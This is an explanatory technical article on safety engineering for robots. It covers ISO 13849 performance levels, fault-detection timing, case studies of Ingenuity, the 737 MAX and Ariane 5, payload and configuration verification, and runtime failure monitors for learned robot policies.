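For one robot, a rate of 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures an hour means one in about 114 years of continuous running. A company with 1,000 robots that each work 4,000 hours a year should expect four such failures a year, and an undetected one about every two and a half years.

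The current edition of the standard, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2023), replaced the 2015 edition. It sorts safety functions into five performance levels, from PL a (least reliable) to PL e (most reliable). The main measure is PFH, the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. The bands below come from Lundteigen, and the last column converts them into years of continuous operation.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between them |
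|---|---|---|
| PL a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 11 years |
| PL b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years |
| PL c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years |
| PL d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| PL e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

By its rate of dangerous failures alone, the sensor in the example falls in PL c without its checks and in PL d with them. But a performance level applies to the whole safety function, from the sensor to the brakes. According to *The dual aspects of robot safety* (Brandt, 2023), an article for the robot maker Universal Robots, most safety functions on industrial robots need fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures an hour in total, including those of any external safety equipment. Suppose the logic and the brakes add 5 × 10⁻⁷ an hour. The total is then 6 × 10⁻⁷ with the checks, which is still PL d, and 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ without them, which is only PL c.

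The standard also limits how reliable designers can assume parts to be. For most designs, they must assume at least 1.14 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures an hour in each channel, even if the parts are better. If the example sensor were a whole channel, its undetected failure rate would rise slightly, to 1.14 × 10⁻⁷ an hour. According to ISO's technical report, this rule forces designers to use redundancy and testing to reach the higher levels.

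According to Lundteigen, a single channel without tests can reach at most PL c. With tests that cover at least 90% of dangerous failures, a single channel of highly reliable parts can reach PL d. Two channels can reach PL d with 60% coverage, but PL e requires two channels and about 99% coverage.

One of Lundteigen's examples shows how much these limits matter. A switch on a circular saw's door operates a contactor, a heavy relay that cuts the motor's power. The tests cover 60% of the switch's dangerous failures and 75% of the contactor's. Because the contactor fails about ten times as often, the weighted average is 73.6%, close to the contactor's figure. The table in the same chapter starts medium coverage at 90%, so the single-channel design reaches only PL c, and the saw needs PL d. Lundteigen nevertheless calls the coverage medium and accepts the design.

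According to DGUV, a tested single channel must also run its tests generally at least 100 times as often as the robot needs the safety function, unless each test runs at the moment the function is needed and still leaves time to prevent the hazard. If people step in front of the warehouse robot ten times an hour, its scanner needs 1,000 tests an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds.

These calculations cover only random hardware failures. The standard addresses systematic failures, such as a software error or a designer's decision to rely on one sensor, through separate requirements for the design process. A robot can therefore have a very low PFH and still have a software error that makes every scan late.

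### Detecting the fault before it does harm

Detecting a fault prevents harm only if the robot then reaches a safe state in time. For a robot that stops, the condition is

t_detect + t_react + t_stop < t_harm.

t_detect is the time from the fault to the alarm, t_react is the time from the alarm until the brakes start to act, and t_stop is the time the brakes then need to stop the robot. The limit, t_harm, is the time from the fault until someone could get hurt if nothing intervened.

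The 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 requires designers to specify a permitted response time for every safety function. DGUV describes this as the time between the demand for the function and the safe state. When the demand comes from a fault alarm, the designer has to add the time needed to detect the fault.

In an invented example, a factory arm moves its tool at 0.25 m/s towards a worker's hand 10 cm away. The encoder sticks on a joint 0.8 m from the tool. The controller keeps receiving the old angle, so it calculates that the joint is lagging behind and applies more torque. If this accelerates the tool at 5 m/s², the tool reaches the hand after 156 ms, which is t_harm.

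A second encoder, on the motor, reveals the fault once the two readings differ by more than the designer's tolerance. The brakes engage 20 ms later and slow the tool at 10 m/s². The next table shows how the tolerance affects the result.

| Tolerance | Time to detect | Total time until the arm stands still | Distance the tool moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1° | 40 ms | 115 ms | 3.9 cm |
| 2° | 67 ms | 155 ms | 6.4 cm |
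| 3° | 89 ms | 188 ms | 8.8 cm |
| 4° | 108 ms | 216 ms | 11.2 cm |

Tolerances of 1° and 2° meet the timing condition, though 2° leaves almost no margin. A tolerance of 3° fails it, but the tool would still stop just short of the hand, because a braking tool covers less distance than one that keeps accelerating. The condition therefore errs on the safe side in this example. With a tolerance of 4°, the tool hits the hand.

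Late detection also lengthens the stop, because the arm gains speed until the brakes act. If the hand were 3 cm away, the tool would reach it in 70 ms, and even a check with a 1° tolerance would be too slow. The designer would then have to limit the motor's torque or keep people farther away.

The example uses mechanical brakes, which work without measuring the joint's angle. A fallback that moved the arm to a resting position would need the encoder that has just failed.

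### A mistimed camera on Mars

On 22 May 2021, NASA's Mars helicopter Ingenuity landed safely after its navigation camera supplied misleading data for much of its sixth flight. Håvard Grip, its chief pilot, describes the flight in NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly*.

Ingenuity estimated its motion with an inertial measurement unit, which measures acceleration and rotation. Small errors in these measurements add up, so the helicopter corrected its estimates with a downward-facing camera that took 30 pictures a second. For each picture, the software read the timestamp, predicted where rocks and sand ripples should appear, and compared the prediction with the picture. The software used the difference, called a residual, to correct the helicopter's estimated position, speed and attitude, so a camera error could pass into the estimates.

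About 54 seconds into the flight, a glitch lost one picture and put the wrong time on every later one. The software then kept correcting errors that did not exist. If each time was wrong by 1/30 of a second, the interval between two pictures, every picture would seem to show the helicopter 13 cm from where it should be, because it moves that far in 1/30 of a second at its planned speed of 4 m/s.

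Ingenuity began to swing back and forth, tilting more than 20° and drawing surges of power. IEEE Spectrum's *Mars Helicopter Lands Safely After Serious Inflight Anomaly* gives the planned flight time as 140 seconds, so more than half of the flight remained when the glitch occurred. The helicopter still landed within about 5 m of its target.

The simpler checks would have found little wrong, because pictures kept arriving on schedule and each showed real ground. The software might have detected the gap by comparing the recorded times with a counter attached to each picture by the camera.

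NASA credits the landing partly to stability margin. The engineers had designed the flight controls to keep the helicopter stable despite large errors, including errors in timing, and the motors and power system could meet the extra demand. The other reason was that the software did not use the camera during the final descent. The swinging then stopped, and the helicopter levelled out and touched down at its intended speed.

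The engineers had excluded the camera from the descent to keep the motion estimates smooth near the ground, so it was partly luck that this also protected against a camera fault. Navigating without the camera also works only for a short time. A constant accelerometer error of 0.02 m/s² would make the estimated position wrong by 25 cm after 5 seconds but by about 74 m after 86 seconds, roughly the time that remained after the glitch. Ingenuity could therefore land without the camera but could not have flown the rest of its route accurately.

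After the flight, NASA planned to fix the timing problem. Ingenuity kept flying until Flight 72, when it suffered severe damage to its rotor blades, according to NASA JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World*.

### One faulty sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the nose down to help prevent a stall. It relied on measurements of the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed 13 minutes after take-off, killing 189 people. The Associated Press's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (2019) reports that one angle-of-attack sensor had given MCAS wrong data.

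According to AVweb's *Lion Air*, the sensor was miscalibrated and maintenance staff had not detected this. The sensor was therefore working but gave false readings, and MCAS responded to them repeatedly. One of the nine contributing factors in the final report by Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee was that Boeing had designed MCAS to rely on a single sensor, as quoted in Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019).

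The 737 MAX has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of its nose, so MCAS could have compared their readings and switched itself off when they disagreed. The comparison could not have shown which sensor was wrong, but that was unnecessary because pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS in normal conditions. It would not have protected against a maintenance error that gave both sensors the same bias.

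Both aircraft acted on plausible but false data. Ingenuity's controls had enough margin to tolerate the false corrections, and it stopped using the camera before landing. On the 737 MAX, MCAS could push the nose down again after the pilots countered it, and the pilots had to recognise the fault and stop MCAS themselves.

The pilots were therefore part of the fallback, and their reaction time was part of the timing condition. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, Boeing had followed US Federal Aviation Administration guidance that pilots would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air crew took longer. The investigators found that the assumptions about the crew's response and the repeated activations had proved incorrect. Associated Press adds that nobody had told the pilots how to respond quickly if the system malfunctioned.

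Less than five months later, another 737 MAX, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, crashed with 157 people on board. Albright (2019), in *Case Study Lion Air 610*, warns that blaming the aircraft's design alone could obscure the need for better pilot training. Arkansas Online (2019) reports that Boeing changed how the angle-of-attack sensors supply information and improved crew manuals and pilot training.

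## How can a robot tell that it is not the machine that was tested?

A robot can have accurate sensors and still move wrongly, because its software combines each reading with a model of the machine. When a worker hands the warehouse robot a 14 kg crate, the scanner still measures distances correctly and the encoders report the right joint angles. But the software calculates the motor torque, braking distance and risk of tipping for a load of at most 10 kg, so all three results may be wrong.

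Checks on individual sensors don't detect that a robot differs from the machine that engineers tested. The robot needs a record of the tested machine and ways to compare itself with that record before and during its work.

### How the robot and its model drift apart

A robot that picks things up changes its payload many times an hour, and its model has to change too. Universal Robots' *How to change payload and center of gravity settings using URScript* (2019) describes a 0.8 kg gripper whose centre of gravity is 52 mm from the end of the arm. When it grips a 1.35 kg workpiece centred at 180 mm, the combined centre of gravity moves to 132 mm. If the tool points sideways, the torque at the end of the arm increases nearly sevenfold, from 0.41 to 2.8 Nm, although the mass less than triples. If a programmer updates the mass but forgets the centre of gravity, the model gives a torque of only 1.1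 Nm.

Repairs and wear have similar effects. If a technician replaces a motor and sets the joint's zero point 2° off, the tip of a 0.8 m arm ends up 28 mm from where the software calculates it to be. Brake linings get thinner and gears develop friction. Someone may also copy the settings from a neighbouring robot that carries a lighter tool.

New software can also make a robot less safe. Universal Robots warned that robots running versions 5.17.0 to 5.25.0 of its software could fail to reject remote commands. If someone had opened the robot's network ports, an outsider could start it moving while an operator stood within reach.

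### Checking the settings before work starts

A robot's configuration identity is the list of parts, software versions, calibration data and safety settings that its safety evidence covers. Software can check some of this list. According to ABB's *Functional safety and SafeMove* (2025), the manual for the safety controller on its industrial arms, a robot program can read the safety settings' checksum and the controller's firmware version. The program can then compare these with the values engineers recorded when they validated the robot.

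MiR's *Safety configuration file* lists five reference checksums for one of the company's mobile robots: one for the safety computer and two for each of its two scanners. Each checksum has 32 bits, so a random change to the settings has about a 1 in 4 billion chance of leaving it the same.

A checksum can detect changes only in the data it covers. In *Get safety configuration unique identifier via script*, a thread on the Universal Robots forum, a user asked whether the robot's checksum would change if somebody altered a separate area scanner. The answer was no, because the checksum covers only the robot's own safety settings. It also stays the same if someone hangs a 10 kg weight on an arm configured for 2 kg.

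People also have to keep the record accurate. At ABB, the person who validates each safety function signs for it in a report that contains the parameters and the checksum. A responsible user then locks the configuration. But according to ABB's *Product manual* for the CRB 1100 arm, running in automatic mode with an unlocked configuration produces only a warning, so a factory that wants a stricter rule has to add one.

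### Testing the machine itself

If a joint is moving when the power goes off, the safety controller may have the wrong position for it afterwards. ABB offers a physical check, in which the arm slowly presses a switch at a known position. The controller calculates the arm's position from the motor angles, the gear ratios and its count of motor revolutions, and accepts the result if it is within half a motor revolution of the stored position. With a gear ratio of 100 to 1, half a revolution is 1.8° at the joint, so the check finds a miscounted revolution but can miss a smaller calibration error.

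Alternatively, an operator can move the arm to a reference position and check by eye that every joint is in the right place. ABB warns that confirming the position without looking can jeopardise safety. Until one of the two procedures succeeds, the arm can move only in manual mode at reduced speed.

Brakes need their own test because a worn brake gives no sign of wear until it is needed. ABB's Cyclic Brake Check tests the brakes one after another and reports any joint with low brake torque. Each test takes 10 to 15 seconds, so six brakes take 60 to 90 seconds. The arm normally moves a few centimetres during the test and must be well away from people.

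The engineer also has to enter the brake check in the safety configuration. Otherwise the arm can still run the check, but the safety controller takes no action if the check is overdue or a brake fails it.

### Comparing measured and predicted torque

Start-up tests cannot catch a wrong payload that the robot picks up later. The residual check from the previous section can help, with r now defined as the measured joint torque minus the predicted torque.

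Suppose an operator has configured an arm for a 2 kg payload, but it is holding 10 kg at a horizontal distance of 0.8 m from its shoulder joint. The arm is standing still, and the model accounts correctly for the arm's own weight. The predicted torque from the payload is 2 × 9.81 × 0.8 = 15.7 Nm, and the actual torque is 78.5 Nm. The unexplained torque is therefore

r = 8 × 9.81 × 0.8 ≈ 63 Nm.

The same residual could mean that the arm is touching a person. If the tool rises and presses a worker's forearm against the underside of a shelf with 78 N, the forearm pushes down on the tool as hard as 8 kg of extra payload would. A force of 157 N at half the distance also gives 63 Nm.

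The controller can stop the arm without first working out whether it is overloaded or pressing on a person. Stopping keeps an overloaded arm from reaching a speed at which its brakes may be unable to stop it, and keeps an arm that is pressing on a person from pushing harder. The designer has to make sure that the brakes can hold the heavier load and that a trapped worker can get free of the stopped arm.

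Moving the arm would help to find the cause. If the arm drew the load in to 0.4 m, a residual from the extra mass would halve to 31 Nm, whereas a residual from a person's push could change in any way. But if a person is the cause, the movement could injure them.

A torque check also depends on the arm's posture. With an alarm threshold of 20 Nm, the 8 kg error triggers the alarm at 0.8 m but not at 0.2 m, where it produces only 16 Nm. If the load hangs directly below the joint, it produces no torque there.

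A wrong payload setting can keep a robot from detecting contact with a person. Suppose the operator has configured 10 kg but the arm is holding only 2 kg. If someone pushes the tool down with 78 N at 0.8 m, the measured torque matches the prediction, so the residual is zero.

### Refusing to work with an unverified payload

ABB removes much of this ambiguity on one arm, the CRB 15000, by restricting where the payload may change. Its Safe Payload Supervision works as follows:

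1. An engineer enters up to eight payloads and up to four zones in which the arm may pick things up or put them down.
2. After the gripper closes, the robot program selects one of those payloads.
3. The arm moves out of the zone in a straight line, at a set speed and with the tool in a set orientation.
4. During this movement, the safety controller compares the joint torques with the model's prediction for each payload. It accepts the selected payload if no other one fits. If several fit, their masses must be close enough to the selected one.
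5. If the check fails, the robot stops. It cannot work automatically again until someone has selected and verified a payload in manual mode at reduced speed.

After a restart, the controller treats the payload as undefined, and someone has to repeat the manual verification.

The check depends on conditions that the designer must guarantee. ABB warns that an outside force during the verification movement, such as a worker leaning on the tool, could lead to a wrong result. The check does not detect whether the arm drops its load outside a zone. It also selects from a list of payloads, so ABB gives no assurance about what happens with an unlisted object. To distinguish similar payloads, the movement must put enough torque on several joints, especially in the wrist.

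How people respond to a stop also matters. The error message in Universal Robots' *CODE 162* lists a wrong payload mass or centre of gravity as the probable cause of the stop. The company tells users to check those settings and classes it as misuse to reset the warning and continue without fixing the cause.

### Which changes call for new tests?

ABB's manual distinguishes between changes that always require renewed validation and changes that someone has to assess.

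| Change | What ABB requires |
|---|---|
| New version of the safety controller's software | Update the safety configuration and validate it again |
| New tool, replaced robot part, rebuilt workplace, changed coordinates or system parameters | The person responsible for safety decides whether to update and validate again |
| New calibration or updated revolution counter | Synchronise the safety controller again |
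| Safety configuration restored from a backup | No new validation |

The second row covers most everyday changes and leaves a lot to judgement. Engineers can decide what to retest by tracing which test results depended on the part that changed. If the warehouse robot gets a gripper that is 10 cm longer, a 10 kg box that sat 0.8 m from the shoulder now sits at 0.9 m and exerts a torque of 88 Nm instead of 78. The engineers should therefore repeat the tests of tipping, braking and contact force. Their tests of the scanner remain valid unless the gripper blocks its view.

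Universal Robots' *General Safety Precautions* warns that combining machines can create new hazards, so a new machine next to the robot can matter as much as a new part.

### Ariane 5 Flight 501

Unchanged software can end up outside its tested range when engineers put it in a new machine. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to software from the rocket's predecessor, Ariane 4.

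The Ariane 5 rocket had two identical inertial units to measure its attitude and movement, one active and one on standby. Part of their software aligned them before launch. It served no purpose after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. On Ariane 4, keeping it running had let the launch team restart an interrupted countdown quickly, which they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need the feature.

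The alignment software calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 had a much higher horizontal velocity early in its flight than Ariane 4, so the value was too large and the conversion failed. Engineers had found seven variables that could cause this error but protected only four, to limit the computer's workload. They believed the other three were physically limited or had a large margin. The Board found no evidence that they had used any trajectory data to check this.

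The error occurred about ten seconds before the alignment software was due to stop running. Each unit responded by shutting down its processor, the standby unit first and the active one 72 milliseconds later. The active unit then sent a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer read as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to their extreme positions, the rocket turned more than 20° into the oncoming air, and the boosters tore away, which triggered the self-destruct system.

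Ariane 4's flight record was evidence only for flights like its own. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board saw a "definite risk" in assuming that earlier use on Ariane 4 had validated the equipment. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the specification for the inertial reference units, and nobody tested a real unit under that trajectory's conditions. According to the Board, a ground test with simulated acceleration signals would have exposed the fault.

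The shutdown was also the wrong safe state. The designers had prepared for random hardware faults, where the broken unit can be switched off because the other one can take over. A design error in shared software disables both. A rocket in flight needs attitude data, and the units could not restart because recalculating the attitude after a shutdown was too difficult. The Board suggested that the units could have kept supplying their best estimates. This would probably have done no harm, since the rocket no longer needed the calculation that had failed.

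ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) announced corrections for both mistakes. The alignment function would switch off after lift-off, a fault would no longer shut down the processor, and engineers would simulate real trajectories on the units' electronics.

### Moving a learned policy to another body

Robot makers now face a similar question when they move a trained neural network to a different arm. In *SkelWAM*, Niu, Xie and colleagues (2026) took policies that work on a Franka Panda arm and ran them on ten other simulated arms. Each policy attempted each of ten tasks ten times on every arm, for a total of 1,000 attempts per policy. The objects and instructions stayed the same, but the grippers, mountings and cameras could differ. Of two leading policies, π0.5 succeeded once and OpenVLA-OFT succeeded twice.

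A table in *Supply Geometry, Learn Execution* (Magassouba, 2026) lists success rates of 96.9% and 97.1% for the same two models on the original arm. Those rates cover 40 tasks instead of ten, but that difference can hardly explain so large a gap.

Policies designed for the transfer did better. SkelWAM, which describes every arm by the same simplified skeleton, succeeded in 43.3% of attempts. Its success rate ranged from 13% on the UR5e to 62% on the UR10e, both Universal Robots arms, so success on one new body is weak evidence of success on another. Magassouba reached 80.2% on five of the ten arms with a policy that receives the positions of objects relative to the gripper instead of camera images. This suggests that much of the loss comes from inferring geometry from images.

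*One Policy, Many Embodiments (2026)* isolated the effect of the robot's body in simulation by keeping the scenes, object layouts and camera positions fixed. The success rate fell from about 89% on the original robot to 35% on the new one.

The size of the drop varies greatly between studies. *Think Less, Act Early (2026)* reports that OpenVLA-OFT, moved from a Franka to an xArm7, succeeded in 61.2% and 58.4% of attempts on two groups of tasks. Niu and colleagues measured a 1% success rate for the same model on the same kind of arm. The tasks differed, and the software that turns the policy's output into joint movements may have differed too. An engineer therefore has to measure the drop on the actual robot rather than take it from a published table.

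Tests on real robots also found large drops in performance. In *LAP*, Zha, Hancock and colleagues (2026) used three robots absent from the training data, with two tasks on each and 20 trials per task. One was a Franka arm with a different gripper and wrist camera. All the publicly released models they tested scored zero, including one that had performed well on the set-up its developers had tuned it for. The new model, LAP-3B, learned from movements described in words, such as "move forward 5 cm", and succeeded in more than half of the trials. Harder tasks still required training on the new robot.

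Such retraining does not always restore performance. *Toward Embodiment Equivariant Vision-Language-Action Policy (2025)* moved policies from a simulated UR5 arm to a Fanuc arm and trained them on 50 demonstrations from the new arm. Some recovered almost fully, but others still lagged, and policies that controlled the joints directly did worst.

These experiments counted unfinished tasks, not injuries, but they show that a policy can keep producing movements that are wrong for the robot's body. A robot should therefore check its model, gripper and camera set-up against the list of configurations for which engineers have qualified the policy, and should not start if its configuration is not listed.

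Even the robot that was tested can be in the wrong physical situation for its policy. In July 2025, a video showed a Unitree H1, a 47 kg humanoid, thrashing as it hung from a crane until the whole apparatus fell, narrowly missing technicians. Cix Liv, who posted the video and whose company stages robot fights, said the team had run a full-body policy while the robot's feet were off the ground (Ngo, 2025, *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears*). Nobody had independently verified the clip, so this is only the operator's account. It is plausible because a policy that balances by pushing against the floor can't correct the robot's posture when its legs hang in the air.

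A start-up check could prevent this. When an H1 stands still, its feet carry about 460 N, so software could estimate the load from the leg torques and block the policy from starting if the load is close to zero.

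## How can a learned controller tell that a situation is new to it?

A start-up check can compare the robot's gripper, cameras and foot loads with a list of what engineers have tested. Engineers cannot write such a list for surroundings and tasks, because a warehouse has too many possible combinations of floors, lighting, objects and people. A learned controller therefore needs a runtime monitor that estimates, while the robot works, whether the controller can still handle the situation. The best published monitors catch most failed attempts in tests, but they also raise false alarms, and their accuracy varies widely between tasks.

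### A policy returns an action for any input

A learned policy is a mathematical function, and its formula doesn't show where the evidence for it ends. Suppose engineers fit a simple rule for the warehouse robot's speed to examples in which the nearest obstacle was 1 to 5 m away:

v = 0.3d,

where v is the speed in m/s and d is the distance in metres. At 5 m the rule gives 1.5 m/s, the robot's limit. At 20 m it gives 6 m/s, and nothing in the formula marks 5 m as the end of the examples. A neural network has millions or billions of coefficients instead of one, but it too returns an answer for every input, including a picture from a camera that someone has knocked sideways.

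Some policies compute a probability for each part of the action they choose, which could serve as a measure of doubt. *SAFE* (2025), a paper on failure detection, tested whether these probabilities separate failed attempts from successful ones. It combined the probabilities into an alarm score in four ways and evaluated each by ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 50%. For the OpenVLA policy, the four methods gave only 50% to 54% on simulated tasks held back for testing. For another policy, π0-FAST, they gave 58% to 69%.

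Engineers have therefore looked for other signals. The table applies the main kinds of monitor to the warehouse robot.

| Kind of monitor | What raises the alarm | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from training data | The camera image is unlike those from earlier runs | A dangerous situation that looks familiar |
| Disagreement | Several networks, or successive plans from one network, call for different movements | A mistake that the policy makes consistently |
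| Failure classifier | The situation resembles earlier failed runs | A kind of failure absent from those runs |
| Vision-language model | A video shows no progress on the task | A failure that is over before the model replies |

An input is out-of-distribution if it is unlike the data on which a learned component was trained or calibrated. Such an input need not be dangerous. A large new poster on a warehouse wall changes the camera image a lot but doesn't affect the robot's braking distance. A thin film of water on the floor may greatly increase the braking distance while barely changing the image.

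### Measuring the distance from familiar data

To measure how unfamiliar an image is, engineers usually have a network reduce it to a list of numbers, called features, and compare these with the features from successful runs. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

D = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)),

where z is the new list of features, μ is the average list and Σ describes how the features normally vary, separately and together. With a single feature, D is the number of standard deviations from the average. If the feature averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2, an image that gives 18 has a distance of 4.

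*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) tested three monitors of this kind on two simulated arms that had to close a box with three lids. When the boxes had sizes absent from the training data, the policy succeeded in 41% of attempts, and all three monitors raised an alarm in every attempt, whether it succeeded or failed. With familiar boxes, one of the three caught only a quarter of the failures.

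The new box sizes were outside the range for which there was evidence, so a designer who wants the robot to stop whenever it leaves its qualified envelope would count even the alarms in successful attempts as correct. Agia and colleagues count them as false because they grade monitors by whether the robot finished its task. The other experiments in this section use the same standard, so their "failures" are unfinished tasks, most of which would hurt nobody.

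### Setting the alarm threshold

Most of these monitors produce a score, and the designer has to choose the score at which the alarm sounds. The usual method is conformal prediction, which sets the threshold from successful runs alone:

1. Engineers run the finished policy under tested conditions until they have, say, 99 successful runs.
2. They note the highest score in each run.
3. They sort these 99 scores and set the threshold at the 95th from the bottom.

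If a new successful run resembles the earlier ones, its highest score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The score exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%, however the scores are distributed.

The number of runs limits how strict the bound can be. With 10 runs, even a threshold set at the highest score leaves a 1 in 11 chance of a false alarm, or about 9%. Agia and colleagues had only 10 such runs for their experiment on a real robot.

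The quality of the runs also matters. Agia and colleagues excluded runs in which the robot succeeded in an unacceptable way, for example by damaging the box, because the monitor would otherwise treat such damage as normal. They also tried setting the threshold from the demonstrations used to train the policy, which would have made the extra runs unnecessary, but false alarms rose significantly because the policy's own movements differ from the demonstrations.

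Conformal prediction doesn't limit the number of missed failures. With the threshold set as above, a monitor that assigns random scores would raise a false alarm in 5% of successful runs, as guaranteed, but would also catch only 5% of failures. Agia and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives no formal guarantee of detecting failures. Such a guarantee would require failed runs for calibration and would cover only failures similar to those.

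The bound on false alarms is also weakest in new conditions, which is when the robot needs the monitor. If the floor, the lighting or the task has changed, a new run may no longer resemble the calibration runs, so the chance of a false alarm can be far from 5%.

### Learning from successful runs only

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, a monitor that needs no examples of failure. This is useful because a robot can fail in more ways than its makers can list. Even in a simulated task as simple as putting a square part on a peg, one policy dropped the part early, dropped it late, set it down at various angles or never picked it up.

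Of the scores tested, logpZO worked best. It uses a network trained to turn the features of successful runs into numbers that look like random noise, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The score is the sum of the squares of these numbers. If there are 100 numbers, a familiar situation scores about 100, because each square averages 1. An unfamiliar situation tends to produce numbers further from 0, and so a higher score.

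The threshold changes during the run because a normal score may rise at some stages of a task, such as when the gripper closes. Conformal prediction produces a curve of thresholds, and a successful run's scores should stay below it from start to finish with the chosen probability.

Xu and colleagues tested the monitor on four simulated tasks and on a real two-armed robot that folded a towel and cleaned up a spill. In some simulated runs, they shifted the camera by 10 cm partway through. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs without an alarm. Random guessing would score 50%. The best scores averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot.

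Xu and colleagues also tested the real robot under conditions that differed from those used for calibration. They crumpled the towel and put an unfamiliar blue spatula beside it, or replaced the usual white or grey cleaning towel with a green one. With the original thresholds, some monitors then flagged nearly every successful run, although the researchers add that many of these runs were slow or jerky and perhaps deserved an alarm. New thresholds based on successful runs under the changed conditions worked better, but a robot has no such runs when it first meets new conditions.

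### Sentinel: checking plans and progress

Agia and colleagues built a monitor called Sentinel, which combines two checks because policies fail in different ways. Sometimes a policy keeps changing its plan, and the robot jitters or hits something. At other times the policy smoothly carries out a wrong plan, such as putting an object in the wrong place.

The first check, STAC, looks for changes of plan. The policies in the study plan 16 movements at a time, carry out the first 4 or 8, then plan again. Each new plan overlaps the previous one by 12 or 8 movements, and STAC compares the overlapping parts.

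Comparing two single plans would cause false alarms, because these policies choose partly at random among several good options. If a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, one plan may go left and the next right without anything being wrong. STAC therefore samples many plans each time, 32 or 256 depending on the task, and compares the two sets. If half the plans go left both times, the difference is close to zero. If nearly all of them go left and a moment later nearly all go right, it is large. The differences add up over the run,

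η = D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₙ,

and the alarm sounds when the total η exceeds a threshold set by conformal prediction. Adding them up allows STAC to catch a slight but persistent jitter. That changing plans go with failure is a hypothesis, as *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), which describes the same method, makes clear.

To detect smooth failures, Sentinel sends a video of the run so far to a vision-language model, a neural network that answers questions about images. The prompt includes a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. The model writes questions about what the robot and the objects are doing, answers them, and then outputs "ok" or "failure". Sentinel stops the robot if either check raises an alarm.

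Sentinel detected over 97% of failures across all its tests, without using any examples of failure in its setup. The tests covered three simulated tasks and one on a real robot, and the detection rate varied between them. In one simulated task, pushing a T-shaped block into place, STAC, tested on its own, caught 95% of failures with a false-alarm rate below 5%. The table covers the other tasks.

| Task and type of failure | Caught by STAC | Caught by vision-language model | Caught by Sentinel | Sentinel's false alarms |
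|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a box, erratic failures | 99% | 77% | 100% | 13% |
| Closing a box, smooth failures | 65% | 88% | 96% | 14% |
| Covering an object with a cloth, smooth failures | 12% | 85% | 88% | 11% |
| Pushing a chair under a table, real robot | 80% | 90% | 100% | 10% |

STAC missed nearly nine out of ten failures in the cloth task, in which the policy released the cloth too early but without erratic motion. The vision-language model caught most of the failures that STAC missed. But an alarm from either check stops the robot, so the combination also produces false alarms from both. Its false-alarm rate is two to three times the 5% for which the researchers had set STAC's threshold. The chair task had only ten failed and ten successful runs, so its 10% false-alarm rate represents a single false alarm.

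The vision-language check's false-alarm rate depended heavily on the model. In the box task, GPT-4o wrongly flagged 9% of successful runs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 65%. In the cloth task, GPT-4o wrongly flagged 95% and Claude 16%, which fell to 7% when the researchers asked Claude in three different ways and took the majority answer. These models date from 2024 and newer ones may well do better, but a designer would still have to test the chosen model on the robot's own tasks.

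GPT-4o also took 14 seconds on average to reply. In that time the warehouse robot could travel 21 m, so this check suits only failures that don't need an immediate response. STAC is faster, but reports of its computing time differ. Agia and colleagues call it negligible, whereas Xu and colleagues measured 1.45 seconds per check with 256 sampled plans, compared with 0.04 seconds or less for logpZO.

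### Learning from failed runs

A monitor can also learn directly from examples of failure. The monitor in *SAFE* reads the features that a policy computes just before it produces an action. In some simulated tests, these features moved into the same region whenever the policy was failing, even on different tasks. A small network with one or two layers learns from successful and failed runs to turn the features into a failure score. Each check takes less than a millisecond.

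The researchers then tested the monitor on tasks absent from both its training and its calibration. In simulation it reached a ROC-AUC of 78%, compared with 74% for the best alternative. On a real arm, they held back three of 13 tasks in each test, and no monitor exceeded 64% on those three. The real tasks were more varied, and successful and failed runs no longer formed clearly separate groups, which probably explains the drop. Conformal prediction also lost accuracy on held-back tasks. In three of five sets of tests, the false-alarm rate exceeded the level the researchers had chosen.

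*SAFE* also notes that in one of its simulators, a run ends as soon as the robot succeeds, whereas a failed run continues until time is up. A monitor that only counted the seconds would therefore appear to detect failures perfectly. To prevent this, *SAFE* compares all runs of a task over the same length of time.

The monitors described so far assess what has already happened or what the policy is planning. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) also predicts what a planned movement would lead to. One network estimates from the camera images how likely the current run is to fail. A second network takes the same images and the policy's proposed movements, and predicts the scene's features after those movements. The first network's final stage then estimates the risk of failure from these predicted features. ReAP raises an alarm if either the current or the predicted risk is too high, so it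 can in principle stop a robot before a bad movement.

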